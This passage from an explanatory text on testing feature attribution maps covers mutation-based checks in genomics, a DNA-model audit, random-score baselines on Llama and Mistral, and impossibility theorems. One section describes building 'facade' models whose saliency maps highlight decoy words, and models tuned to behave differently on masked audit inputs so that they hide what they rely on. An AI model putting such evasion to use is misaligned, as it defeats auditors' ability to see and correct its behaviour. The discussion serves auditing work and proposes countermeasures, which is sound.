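In *Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data*, Ozbulak, Kang and colleagues avoided fillers by using point mutations, which swap one real letter for another. They compared seven attribution methods this way and judged layer-wise relevance propagation the most suitable. It identified the importance of the Kozak sequence (the letters around a start codon that help a cell begin making a protein) and the harm done by premature stop codons.

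A good curve does not fully validate a map. The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not test their size or sign. Masked inputs also differ from the training data, a problem discussed under perturbation methods. Finally, the test favours methods that resemble it. ISM, for example, ranks positions by the effect of changing one letter, so it has an advantage when the test changes letters one after another.

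### Planting a known pattern

The most direct check is to train a network on data where it is known which parts of the input determine the label. Bastings and colleagues did this by adding artificial tokens to film reviews, and several of the DNA studies described earlier inserted motifs into random sequences.

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) tested attribution methods on images with two blocks. The signal block contained a handwritten digit that determined the class, and the null block had no bearing on the class. In standard networks, the input gradient and five other attribution methods highlighted both blocks.

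One possible reason is that the network has to look for the digit in both places, so its output would change if part of a digit appeared in the null block. Similarly, if a DNA sequence contains CATA, changing the C to G would create a GATA site, so a saliency map may highlight the C even though the sequence has no site there. The map correctly shows sensitivity, but it misleads a reader who takes it to show which letters produced the current output.

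A map that misses a planted pattern is wrong only if the network uses that pattern. Removing the pattern from the input and rerunning the network usually shows whether it does, provided the input contains no second copy. If the map finds the pattern, that result applies only to the network trained on the altered data. A method that finds one decisive token may still fail on a network that combines hundreds of weak signals.

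### An audit on protein binding

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, looked at how often researchers in genomics run such checks, then ran several themselves. They searched for papers from 2010 to 2025 whose abstracts mention both interpretability and genomic or protein data, and found 3,575. They used a language model to extract the details from each paper. One of them checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with its output 98 per cent of the time.

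In 86 per cent of the papers, the researchers used a single interpretation method. Nearly half relied on looking at the results, and only 2.81 per cent did laboratory experiments to confirm them. Most showed one to three successful examples, typically without saying whether others had failed. The search terms also cover attention weights and tables of gene activity, so these figures describe the whole field, not just attribution maps of sequences.

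For the audit, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned three DNA models (DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3) to predict where five proteins bind. They tested five attribution methods, which were DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, ISM, LIME and the Categorical Jacobian, which measures how changing one position alters the model's predictions at the others. They did not test plain gradient times input, so the audit provides only indirect evidence about it, through the related methods DeepLIFT and integrated gradients.

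The methods agreed poorly. Averaged over models and proteins, the rank correlation between pairs of methods ranged from −0.021, for integrated gradients and the Categorical Jacobian, to 0.373, for ISM and LIME. All scores were absolute values, so differences in sign can't explain the disagreement. However, most positions in a long sequence matter little, and their ranking may be mostly noise, which would lower the correlation.

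DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, the pair of methods that agreed most, shared about 13 of their top 20 positions, or roughly two thirds. Zhou and colleagues report this overlap as a Jaccard similarity of 0.494 and conclude that methods agree on fewer than half of the most important positions. But Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared positions by the number that appear in either set, not by 20, so it understates how much of each top 20 is shared.

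The next test compared the maps with binding sites confirmed by experiments. For each sequence, it measured how much of the known motif fell within the stretch of the same length that had the highest total score. The table shows the results for Nucleotide Transformer v3, the most accurate of the three models.

| Protein | Why they chose it | Model accuracy | Typical overlap with the motif |
|---|---|---|---|
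| CTCF | Long, clear motif | 0.950 | Median above 0.5 |
| MAX | Long, clear motif | 0.885 | Median 0.2–0.4 |
| GATA1 | Short motif | 0.941 | Median 0.2–0.4 (near 0 for the Categorical Jacobian) |
| SP1 | Binds GC-rich DNA | 0.872 | Close to 0 |
| TBP | Binds AT-rich DNA | 0.853 | Close to 0 |

Recovering true binding sites tests the model and the method together, so the near-zero results for SP1 and TBP do not necessarily mean that all five methods failed. Zhou and colleagues matched the negative sequences to the positive ones by chromosome and length, but not by composition. A model could therefore reach a good accuracy on SP1 largely by measuring how much G and C a sequence contains, and a faithful map of that model would spread its scores over many letters and miss the site. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to background composition confounding the explanations, but the models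 themselves may rely on composition. Mutating the confirmed sites would help to separate these two possibilities. If the predictions barely changed, low scores at those sites would describe the model correctly.

The deletion test leaves the same doubt. Integrated gradients did best for most proteins, but for SP1 and TBP the areas under the deletion curves were close to 1 for every method. If the curves ran until every letter was masked, the model's prediction must have stayed high even with most of the sequence masked, and hardly any ranking of the letters could have scored well. Reporting the prediction for a fully masked sequence would show whether this happened.

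The two worst results may also be based on few sequences. More than 88,000 sequences have confirmed sites, but these include the training data, and the paper describes the motif test as using test sequences. If the confirmed sites are spread evenly, the test used about 56 sequences for SP1 and 77 for TBP.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using at least three methods of different kinds, comparing them with random scores, and reporting results for all test sequences instead of chosen examples. This is sound advice, although they don't report random scores for their own tests. They also advise researchers to stop if the methods strongly disagree. That seems too strict because it would rule out CTCF, where all five methods found the motif reasonably well.

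### Random scores as a rival on Llama and Mistral

Comparisons with random scores can mislead as well, if the test rewards something other than a good ranking. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Grad-ELLM*, found such a flaw in soft masking, a test for language models that Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024. It scales a map's scores to between 0 and 1 and keeps each token with a probability equal to its score. Tokens that it doesn't keep become zero vectors. The test has two measures, and higher is better for both:

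- Sufficiency is how much of the original prediction survives when the program keeps the high-scoring tokens.
- Comprehensiveness is how much the prediction changes when it removes them.

A map with higher scores overall keeps more of the text, so it preserves more of the prediction, whichever words it ranks highest. On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 tokens on average and input times gradient kept 19, so the random scores did better on sufficiency, at 0.132 compared with 0.086.

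Huang and Chan's correction gives every map the same expected number of tokens. It raises each score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average over the $m$ tokens equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_i s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01 keep 0.85 tokens on average. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the scores become 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which keep 1.5 tokens on average without changing their ranking. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

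Even with the correction, input times gradient did worse than random scores in 17 of 20 comparisons. The comparisons covered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, each tested on five datasets with two measures.

This looks less damning in light of an experiment in the paper's appendix, which repeats the test but reuses the attention weights from the original text, so that blanking one token can't redirect attention among the others. Input times gradient won 19 of the 20 comparisons in that experiment. The table gives the averages over the five datasets.

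| Measure | Llama, input times gradient | Llama, random | Mistral, input times gradient | Mistral, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.329 | 0.379 | 0.334 | 0.333 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.974 | 1.078 | 0.401 | 0.548 |
| Sufficiency, attention fixed | 0.582 | 0.482 | 0.551 | 0.476 |
| Comprehensiveness, attention fixed | 0.523 | 0.466 | 0.611 | 0.602 |

This suggests that input times gradient picks out tokens whose content matters, but does not predict how attention shifts when many tokens are removed at once. It also did better on ordinary deletion and insertion curves, which use only the order of the scores. It beat random scores in 11 of 12 comparisons on the three classification datasets.

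Comprehensiveness divides the change in the prediction from removing some tokens by the change from blanking the whole text, so a value above 1 means that removing some tokens changes the prediction more than removing them all. Random scores reached a comprehensiveness of 2.381 for Llama on one dataset of yes-or-no questions. A blank text is clearly a poor reference there, and averages that include such values mean little.

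Huang and Chan designed a method that combines gradients with attention to give well-calibrated scores. It had the best average in three of the four main comparisons and came second to random scores in the fourth, but it did worse than several older methods on insertion curves. The ranking of methods therefore depends on whether a user needs scores in the right order or in the right proportions.

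### Models built to produce misleading gradients

Earlier examples added terms to a model that changed its gradients but not its predictions. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020), Junlin Wang, Jens Tuyls and colleagues showed that this also works on real language models. They trained a second network, which they call a facade, to have almost no influence on the prediction but very large gradients at words they chose, such as "the" and "of". They then merged its layers with the original model's.

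The merged model classified text as before, but its saliency maps now highlighted the chosen words. The trick worked for sentiment analysis, for judging whether one sentence follows from another and for question answering. A company could use it to hide that its model relies on, say, an applicant's name.

Randomising the weights would not catch the manipulation, because the map depends on the weights, including those of the facade. A deletion curve probably would, because removing "the" and "of" would barely change the prediction, so the map would do no better than random scores. Someone who expects such a test could train the model to behave differently on masked text, so an auditor has good reason to replace words with realistic alternatives instead of masking them.

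This work shows that correct predictions don't guarantee informative gradients, and that a map is poor evidence about a model whose supplier has something to hide. It doesn't show that typical maps are wrong, because ordinary training doesn't reward a facade.

### Reducing an input to nonsense

Shi Feng, Eric Wallace and colleagues found a mismatch in models that nobody had tampered with. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), they estimated each word's importance with gradient times input, then repeatedly removed the lowest-scoring word for as long as the prediction stayed the same.

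One model had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a passage of text. When the procedure cut the question down to the single word "did", the model still gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People who saw such reduced inputs could not work out the right label.

The words left at the end were often different from the ones highlighted at the start. They should have matched if the gradient scores had identified the words that the model needed. Each removal looks harmless, but it changes the scores, and a word that ranked highly in the full question can become dispensable later. A map for the full question describes the model's response near that input, and the reduced question is far from it.

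The problem comes partly from the model, which was not trained to answer the one-word question "did" and should have become less confident when given it. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned their models to be less certain about reduced inputs. The words left after reduction then made more sense, and accuracy on normal text did not fall.

The example also shows a weakness in sufficiency tests. The word "did" passes such a test, since the model gives the same answer when the question is reduced to that word. This does not show that the model answered the full question because of "did".

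### What the impossibility theorem covers

Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, and linear if its map for a sum of models is roughly the sum of their maps. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The plain gradient is not complete, and gradient times input is complete only in special cases, so the theorem doesn't cover them in general.

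The theorem applies to any rule that uses the scores to infer how the output behaves when the input changes, for instance whether it rises or falls. If the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, and neural networks easily form such a class, then in the worst case the rule does no better than guessing, meaning that it is no more likely to report a behaviour when the behaviour is present than when it is absent.

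For example, suppose a model depends only on the second letter of a sequence, and outputs 1 for the A in our sequence and 0 for the G in the baseline. Completeness and linearity then give the A a score of 1 and every other position a score of 0. The A's score correctly describes the change from G to A, but it contains no information about a change from A to C, because it would be the same whether the model output 5 or −5 for a C.

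The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't imply that every map of a trained network is useless. Training may produce networks regular enough for the scores to be informative, but neither completeness nor linearity guarantees this. Zhou and colleagues therefore cite the theorem against researchers who take a method's axioms as proof that it is reliable. Gradients are not exempt in practice either, since, as shown earlier, we can add a term that changes the estimated effects of substitutions at a position to any values without changing any prediction.

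Bilodeau and colleagues point out that once a user has defined the task, running the model repeatedly on the relevant inputs can work better than a complicated attribution method. To learn what happens when the A becomes a C, we can make that substitution and run the model once. When there are too many inputs to try, such as every pair of substitutions in a long sequence, a map can still help to shortlist them.
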